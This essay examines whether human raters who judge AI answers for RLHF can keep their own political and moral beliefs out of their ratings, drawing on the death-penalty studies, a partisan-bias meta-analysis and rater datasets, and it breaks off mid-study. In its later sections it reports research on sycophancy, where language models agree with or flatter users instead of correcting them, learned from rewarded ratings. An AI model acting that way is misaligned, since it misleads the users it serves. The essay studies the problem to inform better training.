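# Can human raters set aside their own beliefs when judging AI answers?

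## How people rate AI answers and what they are told to judge

Human raters are people whom AI companies pay, or simply ask, to judge a language model's answers. They usually read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train models to produce more answers like the ones raters chose, so these judgements help determine how a chatbot writes, what it refuses to do and how it handles a dispute.

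Companies ask raters to judge the quality of an answer, including its accuracy, reasoning, completeness and clarity. But a rater who opposes the death penalty may think an answer is better partly because it also opposes the death penalty. The agreement effect is how much a rating rises when the rater shares the answer's conclusion and the rest of the answer stays the same. If raters cannot keep this effect out of their judgements, a model trained on their ratings may learn their opinions as well as their standards.

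### One rating from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should the death penalty be abolished?" The developer has the model write two answers. Answer A favours abolition and answer B opposes it. The side an answer favours on a disputed question is its slant. A rater reads the prompt and both answers, with the company's guidelines at hand, and marks on a scale which answer is better. According to Lambert's textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a common scale has five points and runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, used eight points in its early work, an even number that leaves no room for a tie. For training, its developers kept only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly.

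That record is a preference label, and it doesn't include the rater's reason. A rater who chose A because its argument was tighter and a rater who chose A because executions horrify them produce the same label. The label also doesn't mean that A is correct, since, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected ratings for InstructGPT, a model it built before ChatGPT. Raters saw between four and nine answers to each prompt. They scored each answer's quality from 1 to 7, marked whether it had certain features, such as expressing an opinion or a moral judgement, and then ranked the whole set. Ranking nine answers produced a preference label for each of 36 pairs. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most of the comparisons.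 The labels for a prompt about the death penalty would therefore usually all have come from one person, with nobody of the opposite view to offset them.

The labels are then used to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Developers adjust it until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For InstructGPT, raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, while the last stage used a different set of 31,000 prompts without human labels. A pattern that the reward model learns from the first set can therefore affect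 answers to prompts that no rater saw.

Direct preference optimisation, a later method, uses the same labelled pairs to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. Both methods produce a preference-trained model, which gives the kind of answers that raters, or a reward model built from their labels, would score highly. Companies also let customers train models on such pairs. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends this for "subjective user preferences that are hard to define" in other ways.

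Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT hedged too much, sometimes telling users that a simple question had no single answer. They suspected, but did not test, that their own guidelines were behind this. They had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, so the raters may have favoured cautious answers and the reward model may have learned that preference. A political leaning shared by the raters would reach the model the same way.

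### Where human labels still enter

AI systems now supply many of the labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly replace slow, expensive human raters with a language model. In mathematics, developers can often have a program check the answer, so no judgement is needed. Lambert calls the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models unknown.

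Some developers still use human judgements of AI answers. In July 2026 Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind lists human-preference data among the training materials in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, and Google does the same for Gemma 4. None of these documents gives a quantity. Ordinary users also judge answers when they press a thumbs-up button or pick between two replies in a chat window, but they have no rating guidelines to follow. Some developers train on those clicks, and others use them only to compare models.

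Human labels are also used as the standard for AI judges, which may favour longer answers, the answer that comes first, or text from models like themselves. Xia and colleagues warn that mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels does not generally remove these biases. They instead measure how the AI judge differs from human raters on a small sample and subtract the difference. This method treats the human preference as correct. If the people in that small sample rated answers higher for agreeing with their own beliefs, the correction would push the whole set of AI labels towards the same error.

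### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35, and 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American.

OpenAI first screened candidates by comparing their judgements with those of its own researchers, looking for roughly 75 percent agreement on which texts were sensitive, including political ones, and on how to rank answers. This kind of screening removes careless workers, but it can't be used to distinguish candidates who judge well from those who happen to share the researchers' views on contested matters. The raters who passed agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Their disagreements may have come from differences in care, taste or belief.

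The work has since become an industry. Lambert describes developers buying labels from specialist vendors, who deliver weekly over a contract of perhaps six weeks and charge around $500,000 for a smaller order. In September 2025 The Guardian reported, citing workers, that the team of "super raters" who judge Google's AI answers through the contractor GlobalLogic had grown to almost 2,000, most of them in the United States and working in English. Raters who come largely from one country bring that country's political disagreements to the work. The super raters' pay started at $21 an hour, against $16 for generalist raters.

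### What guidelines tell raters about their own opinions

OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. The company told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The instructions Ouyang and colleagues printed in their paper are from the final evaluation and include no rule about raters' own opinions. If anything, they invite personal taste, since they told raters to decide borderline cases by asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help. The researchers acknowledged that the contractors' beliefs and backgrounds might affect labels that depended on value judgements.

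Google is more direct with the people who rate its search results. Its *General Guidelines* (2025) forbids ratings based on "personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs, or political views". The rule dates from December 2019 (Search Engine Land, 2019). Google wrote the document for search, but the September 2025 edition also has examples of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results (Search Engine Land, *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, 2025). The passage containing the rule gives no method for following it. Google tells raters there to use their best judgement and to represent "the cultural standards of your rating locale", which means replacing their own outlook with the local one. This gives raters very little guidance on questions that divide local people evenly.

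Other companies decide the contested cases themselves. In February 2025 Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* quoted guidelines for the "tutors" who train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In one example, Grok was asked about "Disney's diversity quota" and replied that it could be beneficial for representation. xAI marked the reply as a violation, partly because of its quality: it discussed film characters when the question was about the workforce, and it disclaimed any opinion while giving one. But xAI also warned tutors about answers which state that "both sides have merit when, in fact, they do not". To apply that rule, a tutor must first decide which side has no merit, and the most readily available guide is the tutor's own convictions.

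Meta's rules were longer, at more than 200 pages. They define which chatbot behaviours staff and contractors should treat as acceptable, according to a Reuters report on the leaked document quoted by Willison (2025). Futurism reported that July 2024 safety guidelines at Surge AI, a labelling company whose contractors have worked on Claude, left difficult decisions to the workers. Long rulebooks let the company's beliefs influence ratings more than short ones do, and leave raters less scope to apply their own. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged the company's influence in 2022, when they wrote that they were training InstructGPT towards their own preferences as well as the raters'.

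OpenAI now publishes its general rules for model behaviour. RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* reported that the company meant the first version, from 2024, to guide researchers and data labellers. Most guidelines that raters work from still reach the public only through leaks and press reports, if at all, so it is not known how many raters have received an instruction like Google's.

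### Three kinds of question

What setting beliefs aside means depends on the question. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and one answer is Canberra and the other is Sydney. A rater who has always thought it was Sydney should look it up. Here, setting beliefs aside means trusting a reference work over memory, and if the rater doesn't, a second rater or an automatic check will usually catch the mistake.

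The question "Is human activity the main cause of recent global warming?" also has a factual answer. The evidence for yes is very strong, but part of the public rejects it. A rater should score yes higher than no, because accuracy is part of quality. Setting beliefs aside here means judging by the evidence, even when it is unwelcome. But a rater who distrusts the evidence will sincerely mark the accurate answer as inaccurate and feel that they have only checked a fact. Guidelines can settle some of these cases in advance. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters that an answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should reject the premise, and that replying "It's not totally clear" was misleading.

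No reference work settles whether to abolish the death penalty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly distinguishes fields such as mathematics, which have objective criteria of success, from matters where "there is no one morally correct answer". A rater can still compare the two answers on whether their facts are right, whether their reasoning holds and whether they address the other side's best arguments. A rater who sets beliefs aside gives an answer the same marks they would give if equally good work had led to the opposite conclusion. If A and B come out equal, the honest mark is a tie. If the scale has no tie, the rater has to choose on some other basis, which can be their own opinion.

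Questions of this last kind are a minority of the work. OpenAI classified 7.7 percent of the training prompts for InstructGPT's reward model as requesting opinionated content and 1.1 percent as requesting a moral judgement. Those figures describe early customers of a developer tool, and people may well ask today's chatbots for opinions more often. Still, they suggest that an agreement effect would distort ratings on a limited set of topics and could be missed in an average over all prompts.

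### Irving and Askell's case for experiments

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that work on machine learning alone cannot show whether raters can do what such instructions ask. They reasoned that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers ask people many questions and train a model on the answers. If people answered reliably, the only uncertainty left would concern the machine learning. But people have biases, lack expert knowledge, and tend to answer direct questions with quick intuition. Their answers also depend on how they are asked, and "Do you prefer A or B?" may get a worse answer on its own than when it comes with an argument about A and B. How well a training method works with real, biased people is therefore a question about psychology that researchers can answer only by experiment.

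Irving and Askell added that these experiments don't need AI, since people can play the machine's part. Their main interest was debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, but most of their questions apply to any rater. They asked how well people judge without training, whether training can improve their judgment, and whether researchers can identify good judges beforehand. They also asked whether judges with a racial or gender bias could set it aside once someone had pointed it out, or whether debate would make the bias worse.

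Measuring a judge's accuracy normally requires knowing the right answer, and questions of values have no agreed answer. Irving and Askell described a partial way round this problem, using a study of hiring. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and randomly put White-sounding or African American-sounding names on them. On otherwise identical résumés, the name changed the chance of a reply. Because the name should have made no difference, this showed bias without anyone having to know which applicants deserved the job. In the same way, a researcher can test whether a rater favours one side of the death penalty debate without knowing which side is right.

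## Telling agreement apart from quality

Bertrand and Mullainathan could measure the effect of a name because nothing else on the résumé changed. Measuring the effect of agreement on a rating requires the same separation, which a short formula makes explicit:

rating = quality + β × agreement + noise

Quality is the score the rater would give the answer if its conclusion made no difference to them. Agreement is 1 if the rater shares the conclusion and 0 if not. Noise covers whatever varies from one judgement to the next, such as tiredness or a misread sentence. The agreement weight, β, is the number of points the rater adds for agreement. A rater whose β is zero has set their beliefs aside, even if they hold them strongly.

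Suppose a rater who opposes the death penalty uses a seven-point scale and adds one point to answers they agree with (β = 1). Answer A supports abolition and deserves a 4, while answer B opposes abolition and deserves a 4.5. Ignoring noise, the rater gives A a 5 and B a 4.5, so the preference label favours the worse answer. The answer the rater agrees with scores higher unless the other is better by at least β, so this bias changes the label only when the two answers are close in quality.

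### What a correlation leaves open

Knowing the raters' politics may not be enough for a developer to work out β from labels already collected. Suppose raters who oppose the death penalty give answers for abolition an average of 5 and answers against it an average of 4. β could be 1 if the answers are equally good, or 0 if the model writes better answers for abolition. Any mixture of the two explanations would also fit these scores.

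Ratings from people on the other side help separate agreement from quality, but they aren't enough. If supporters of the death penalty give the answers for abolition a 4 and the answers against it a 5, then the answers for abolition aren't better by everyone's standards. But people with different politics may also look for different things in an argument. For example, the answers for abolition might rely on statistics about wrongful convictions, while the answers against it rely on what a murderer deserves. A rater who prefers statistics on every subject will then prefer the answers for abolition. If such raters also tend to oppose the death penalty, their ratings will correlate with their beliefs even if agreement has no effect on how they rate. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would measure that correlation more precisely but wouldn't explain it.

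### Reversing the conclusion

In a reversed-conclusion experiment, the researcher prepares two versions of the same work that differ only in their conclusion, and randomly assigns each rater one of them. Random assignment spreads strict raters, lenient raters and raters who like statistics evenly across both versions. Among raters who hold the same belief, β is the average rating of the version they agree with minus the average rating of the other.

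This assumes that the two versions are equally good, but reversing a conclusion can make a text slightly better or worse. Researchers can correct for that by recruiting people from both sides. Let d be the difference in quality between version 1 and version 2. People who agree with version 1 will rate it higher than version 2 by d + β, and people who agree with version 2 will rate version 1 higher by d − β. Half the difference between the two gaps is β, and half their sum is d. If one side is more biased than the other, half the difference gives the average of the two sides' values of β.

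### The death penalty studies of 1979

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They expected people with strong opinions to accept confirming evidence at face value and look for faults in the rest. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with strong, consistent views, half for the death penalty and half against. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure step by step and repeat it in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

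Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study used figures over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so each method supported deterrence for some students and contradicted it for others. Students first saw only a study's result. They then read a description of its method and criticisms of that method, and rated how well the study was done and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8.

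Supporters of the death penalty rated how well each study was done, giving 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Opponents rated even the study on their own side below zero, so the effect shows only when their ratings of the two studies are compared. Guess and Coppock found the same pattern in 2014 among 118 people online. Each gap below is the rating of the study that found deterrence minus the rating of the other, and the last two columns are calculated using the arithmetic above.

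| Rating | Supporters' gap | Opponents' gap | β | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well done, 1979 | 3.1 | −1.8 | 2.45 | 0.65 |
| Convincing, 1979 | 3.2 | −2.2 | 2.70 | 0.50 |
| Well done, 2014 | 3.24 | −2.81 | 3.03 | 0.22 |
| Convincing, 2014 | 4.10 | −2.22 | 3.16 | 0.94 |

Agreement shifted ratings by two and a half to three points, several times the difference between the studies themselves. These figures, at least those from 1979, probably overstate the effect in ordinary people, because Lord and colleagues chose students with strong opinions. Kahan (2016) also points out in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* that the students had stated their views before they saw evidence against them, so they may have felt obliged to deny that it had influenced them. Later experiments avoid this problem by showing each person only one version of the evidence, and Kahan reports that these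 experiments strongly support the original finding on ratings.

Lord and colleagues also reported that students came away from the mixed evidence with more extreme views, but that claim has held up less well. All the students read both studies, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that genuine polarisation is infrequent. People can therefore give a study a low rating and still learn from it. AI training depends on the rating, because developers don't record any change in the rater's views.

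### Why a rational reader might do the same

A serious objection to calling this bias is that a study is more likely to be bad if it contradicts something you have good reason to believe. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the contradiction can lower your estimate of the study's quality, even if you have no wish to be proved right.

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty does not deter murder and thinks half of all studies are sound. Sound studies are correct 90% of the time, and unsound ones 50% of the time. The reader learns a study's result but not how the researchers got it.

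Suppose 500 of 1,000 such studies are sound. A sound study will agree with the reader if both are right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or if both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The reader should therefore expect 82% of the sound studies, or 410, to agree, along with 250 of the unsound ones. So 62% of the 660 studies that agree are sound, compared with 26% of the 340 that disagree.

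So the reader should give a study a 62% chance of being sound if it agrees with them and a 26% chance if it doesn't. Someone equally sure of the opposite should do the reverse. Together they would produce the pattern found in 1979, with a β of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, and neither would have made an error in reasoning. In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) make this kind of objection to the whole literature, contending that what the experiments measure is "not, in fact, an irrational bias".

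### Judging the method, and counting a belief once

The calculation assumes that the reader sees only the result. In 1979 the students could also read about the method. Suppose our reader studies the method first and decides that the study is 95% likely to be sound. Learning the result should then move that figure to 97% if the result matches the reader's prior belief (what they thought before seeing the evidence) and 87% if it doesn't. The gap shrinks from 36 points to 10, and it would disappear if the method showed for certain whether the study was sound. A prior belief can therefore justify an agreement effect only to the extent that the reader is still unsure of the work's quality.

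Kahan explains why Bayes' rule does not settle the dispute by itself. To apply the rule, a reader multiplies the odds they gave a claim beforehand by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule does not specify where that ratio comes from. A reader may take it from their existing beliefs without breaking the rule, but will then fail to correct a mistaken belief even when given valid evidence against it. Ditto et al. (2019) add in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that, in the extreme case, no credible outside evidence could ever affect the reader's beliefs.

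A reader can also count the same belief twice. Suppose a reader who is 90% sure of a claim sees two studies of unknown quality, one for it and one against. Each should shift the odds by 0.7 to 0.3, in opposite directions, so they cancel and the reader should stay at 90%. But if the reader first marks the agreeable study at 0.62 for soundness and the other at 0.26, then weighs the evidence by those marks, the agreeable study shifts the odds by about 3.0 to 1 and the other by only 1.5 to 1. The reader ends up about 95% sure after reading balanced evidence, because the marks already included the reader's belief and weighing by them added it again.

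When raters share a belief, pooling their labels can count that belief more than once. Suppose three raters took the same belief from the same newspaper. Each learns that a study contradicts it and, without examining the study, puts the chance that the study is sound at 26%. A developer who started at 50% and treated these as three independent judgements would calculate a chance of about 4%, having counted the newspaper's view three times. Each rater's answer may be reasonable, but labels based on what raters found in the work would be more useful, because the developer could then bring in outside knowledge once or leave it out.

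*Is Myside Bias Irrational?* (Levy, 2021) describes a remedy proposed by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, in which people set their prior at 0.5 in situations where favouring their own side is irrational. With that prior, the reader above would give a study a 50% chance of being sound whatever it found, but would also have to disregard whatever they actually knew.

### Which reply fits which question

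The argument about visible quality holds almost completely for questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", because a rater who can look up the answer doesn't need to rely on prior beliefs.

On the cause of global warming, the objection is stronger, because a rater's existing knowledge helps them judge accuracy. Reversing the conclusion also makes the answer worse, so the formula for separating the effect of agreement (β) from the difference in quality (d) can mislead. Suppose informed raters score the accurate answer 4 points higher than the reversed one, and sceptics score it 2 points lower. The formula gives a β of 3 and a d of 1. But the true difference in quality may be 4, in which case the informed raters were unbiased and all the error came from the sceptics. The argument about pooling still holds. A developer learns more from raters who check an answer's sources than from raters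 who each report what they already believed.

The objection has little force on the question of whether to abolish the death penalty. Its calculation needs a truth that sound work tends to report, and no agreed procedure establishes one here. A rater might reply that executions are simply wrong, so any argument for them must contain a flaw. Even then, the rater can look for the flaw in the written argument and name it. If they can't find one, a lower mark for reasoning reflects only their opinion. Both replies to the objection apply to the moral part of such an answer. Its factual claims, such as those about deterrence, should be treated like claims about climate change, though the evidence on either side is weaker.

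Ditto et al. concede that it is reasonable to rely on prior beliefs when judging something one knows little about. A rater with a few minutes to judge an answer about an unfamiliar policy may be in that position, and may lack the time and skill that the reply about visible quality depends on.

### Fifty-one experiments

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments with 18,815 Americans to see how large the effect usually is. They included only experiments in which liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical material that either suited or challenged their politics. They excluded experiments that measured only people's general opinion afterwards, because a supporter and an opponent who learn equally from a study will still disagree, and that disagreement is not a sign of bias.

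The average correlation between how well the material suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it was .245, which equals a gap of about half a standard deviation between ratings of agreeable and disagreeable material. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of agreeable work would beat one of equally good but disagreeable work about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if raters were unbiased. The correlation was .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

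Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly .49, depending on the experiment. The famous 1979 result of .643 is far from typical, even among the six experiments on capital punishment, which averaged .248. Published experiments averaged .266 and unpublished ones .139, which is a reason to treat the overall average of .245 as a high estimate, although a separate statistical check showed no sign that small studies with weak results were missing.

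Only some of the 51 experiments resemble rating AI answers. In 27, researchers kept the content the same and changed who supported it, such as by presenting one welfare policy as the Democrats' or the Republicans'. Chatbot answers seldom come with a party label, and trusting a party you usually agree with can be a sensible shortcut, as Ditto and colleagues acknowledge. The other 24 changed the content, which is closer to reversing a conclusion, and their average bias was almost the same, at .236. The bias was no smaller in the 16 experiments that used scientific evidence, which averaged .268.

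Baron and Jost called the finding that left and right are equally biased a false equivalence. They argued that the original researchers had picked issues and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between the two sides. They also thought it incoherent to speak of bias without a standard of accuracy, and held that good habits of reasoning are more common among liberals. Ditto et al. replied that most of the experiments were not designed to compare the two sides, so the researchers had little reason to tilt the comparison. They admitted they had no evidence that the topics represent politics as a whole.

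Although liberals and conservatives are equally biased on average, a developer who has them rate AI answers can't assume that their biases are equal on the topic at hand. In Bullock's 2011 experiment on health care, the bias effect was .106 for liberals and .449 for conservatives. In an experiment on several social policies by Crawford and colleagues (2013), it was .536 for liberals and −.201 for conservatives, meaning that conservatives leaned slightly towards the liberal material.

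To address whether the effect is irrational, Ditto et al. pointed to cases that a prior belief can hardly excuse. People judged the same dirty campaign trick to be worse when the other party used it. They were also readier to see intimidation in a film of a protest when they opposed its cause. The evidence is weaker for a third example, in which people were more willing to count an unclear ballot mark for their own candidate, because the meta-analysis put that experiment's effect at .041, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ditto et al. also described findings of this kind to 401 people online, and more than 90% called them bias. This suggests that raters would accept this standard for bias if someone applied it to them, but it doesn't refute Baron and Jost, because most people could be wrong about what is rational.

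### Motive or prior belief

Much of the later debate is about what causes this effect. One possible cause is motivated reasoning, in which a person bends a judgement towards a conclusion they want to reach. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that reversing a conclusion cannot isolate motivated reasoning, because the change makes the work both less welcome and less plausible to some readers, and either could lower the rating. Ditto and colleagues had described the same problem in 2018. Researchers have to change some information to change what people want to believe, and that information might itself change the judgement.

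A preference label is the same whether the rater has a mistaken prior or wants a certain answer to win, so β remains the right measure of how far agreement distorts the label. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because better information might help the first kind of rater but do little for the second.

Some researchers have tried to change the motive directly. Kahan describes an experiment on climate change in which some participants first read about geoengineering, technology that might cool the planet without limits on industry. People who favoured free markets then rated the evidence for global warming as stronger. People with the opposite outlook found it less convincing than they did after reading about the need for tighter emission limits. A possible solution isn't evidence about whether the problem exists, so motive seems to explain these shifts. Merola nevertheless argues in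 *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that no earlier experiment had manipulated motives cleanly.

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) was designed to remove the influence of prior beliefs. Participants answered a factual question with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower, from a source that might or might not be reliable. Because participants considered both messages equally likely, which matches Stanovich's prior of 0.5, the content gave them no clue to whether the source was reliable. They still put more trust in messages they wanted to be true, so some motivated reasoning remains even when prior beliefs can't explain it.

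How much motivated reasoning affects an ordinary rating is less certain. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) finds that earlier research does not justify describing partisan motivated reasoning as pervasive. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) still list how to identify it as an open question.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a rater's situation. Participants saw real proposals from American ballots, along with reasons for or against them and the party of some supporters or opponents. The order of this information should not change a rational reader's final view. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reasons, learning the party first should have a bigger effect than learning it last. The experiment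 did not find this difference, although participants rated reasons that fitted their existing beliefs as more persuasive.

In a second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued for the proposal were about 7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. When they knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 points. Raters who compare two answers aren't arguing a side, so their tendency to favor answers they agree with may come more from what they already believe than from a wish to win.

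## What is known about people who rate AI answers

In the partisan-bias experiments, people mostly judged studies, policies and political conduct. Research on people who rate AI answers is newer, and researchers designed most of it to answer other questions. Much of it concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them.

### Answers that match the user's views

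Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether raters were partly responsible for sycophancy. They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of preference labels that Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. GPT-4 then compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that a rater would prefer an answer, other features being equal. The model predicted the rater's choice on new pairs 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

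Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

This evidence is correlational, because nobody had randomly varied which answers matched the user's beliefs. It also concerns the user's beliefs, which may differ from the rater's. Anthropic asked its crowd workers to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Suppose a user calls the death penalty barbaric and wants help with a speech. A rater who supports the death penalty but follows the instruction may prefer the answer that takes the user's side. Their label would count as evidence that raters reward sycophancy, even though they had set their own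 belief aside.

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) repeated the analysis on a larger scale in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to score how much each answer agreed with a claim the user had made, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit approval. The grader also classified the claims, because agreeing with a user who is right is a good answer. Besides HH-RLHF, they studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

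| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, raters chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Part of that preference is justified, as the row for valid factual claims shows.

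Chatbot Arena's figures are the most directly relevant to the agreement effect, because the user who states a moral view also rates the answers. On contested moral claims, where accuracy can't explain much, the gap was nearly 20 points. An agreement effect would produce such a gap, but the two answers usually came from different models, so other differences, such as tone, length or care, might also explain it.

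Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because their organisers asked for different kinds of judgement. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may pick whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment's raters may have been thinking more about values. If so, a company's wording of the task could change how much agreement counts. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't confirm this.

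### Raters who do not share the user's mistake

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test in which the rater and the user were different people. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Crowd workers without internet access then chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that convincingly agreed, with five workers judging each pair. To make the false answers persuasive, the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

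The crowd workers usually preferred the truth, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. A misconception counted as harder if Anthropic's model Claude 2 assigned a higher probability to its being true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 was also less reliable on harder misconceptions, and on the hardest ones it scored the false answer above the helpful correction 45% of the time.

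Nobody recorded what the crowd workers believed beforehand. Someone who chose the false answer may have already held the misconception, which would be an agreement effect, or may have just learned it from a persuasive text. Asking each worker about the claim before showing the answers would have distinguished the two explanations.

### Republicans and Democrats judging the same answers

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall recorded the politics of the people who judged AI answers in their study. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans. Participants compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics without knowing which model wrote which answer. Their main task was to judge an answer's slant.

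*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. Both groups ranked xAI's models as the second most left-leaning. So people can often detect a slant towards their own side, which they must do before they can discount it.

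Raters who detect a slant may still be influenced by it. The researchers also asked how good the answers were, and Hall reported the results of a later round, from late summer 2025, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Republicans and Democrats each rated the quality of answers slanted toward their own party higher than members of the other party did, as would be expected if agreeing with an answer raised its rating. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings, by a wide margin, to answers without a slant.

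These findings are also correlational, because Hall sorted the answers by the slant that people perceived in them. People may be less likely to call an answer slanted if they agree with it, and Democrats did see less left slant than Republicans did in the same models. Some of the apparent preference for neutral answers could therefore be a preference for answers that people already agreed with and so saw as neutral.

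Part of the project avoids this problem. The researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, and people found the resulting answers less biased and better. Neutral answers may also be more complete, though. Harrison writes that Alibaba's model, asked about the death penalty, argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, while a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides. A rater of any politics could prefer Google's answer just because it is more complete.

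This suggests that how much partisanship distorts preference labels depends on which answers a developer asks raters to compare. Raters from both parties may well choose a balanced answer if there is one. If one answer favours abolition and the other opposes it, the label is more likely to depend on the rater's party, as Hall's quality ratings did.

### Experiments that changed the AI's behaviour

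Some researchers have randomly assigned people to AI systems that differ in how agreeable or partisan they are. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 Americans talk with a chatbot about three policy proposals: stricter content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person used one of four versions of the same model, which differed in their instructions. An "objective" version judged claims on their merits, one sycophantic version supported the user mildly, another supported the user strongly, and a baseline version had no special instructions.

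People rated the objective version lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales, although its instructions told it to remain respectful. In a separate test on stated opinions about AI research, the objective version agreed with the user 55% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline and 90% for the strongly sycophantic version.

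The strongly sycophantic version did no better than the baseline, so ratings didn't simply rise with agreement. Perhaps agreement stops helping once a chatbot already agrees most of the time, or perhaps people disliked the objective version's manner more than its opinions. Naveed and Fain say they can't tell, because their instructions changed tone and agreement together. Their participants were also rating a chatbot they had talked with, which may invite warmer or more personal reactions than comparing two written answers.

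*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) varied the partisanship of chatbots. In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines and then checked them with two chatbots in random order. One chatbot relied on left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to express left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Most participants noticed the difference.

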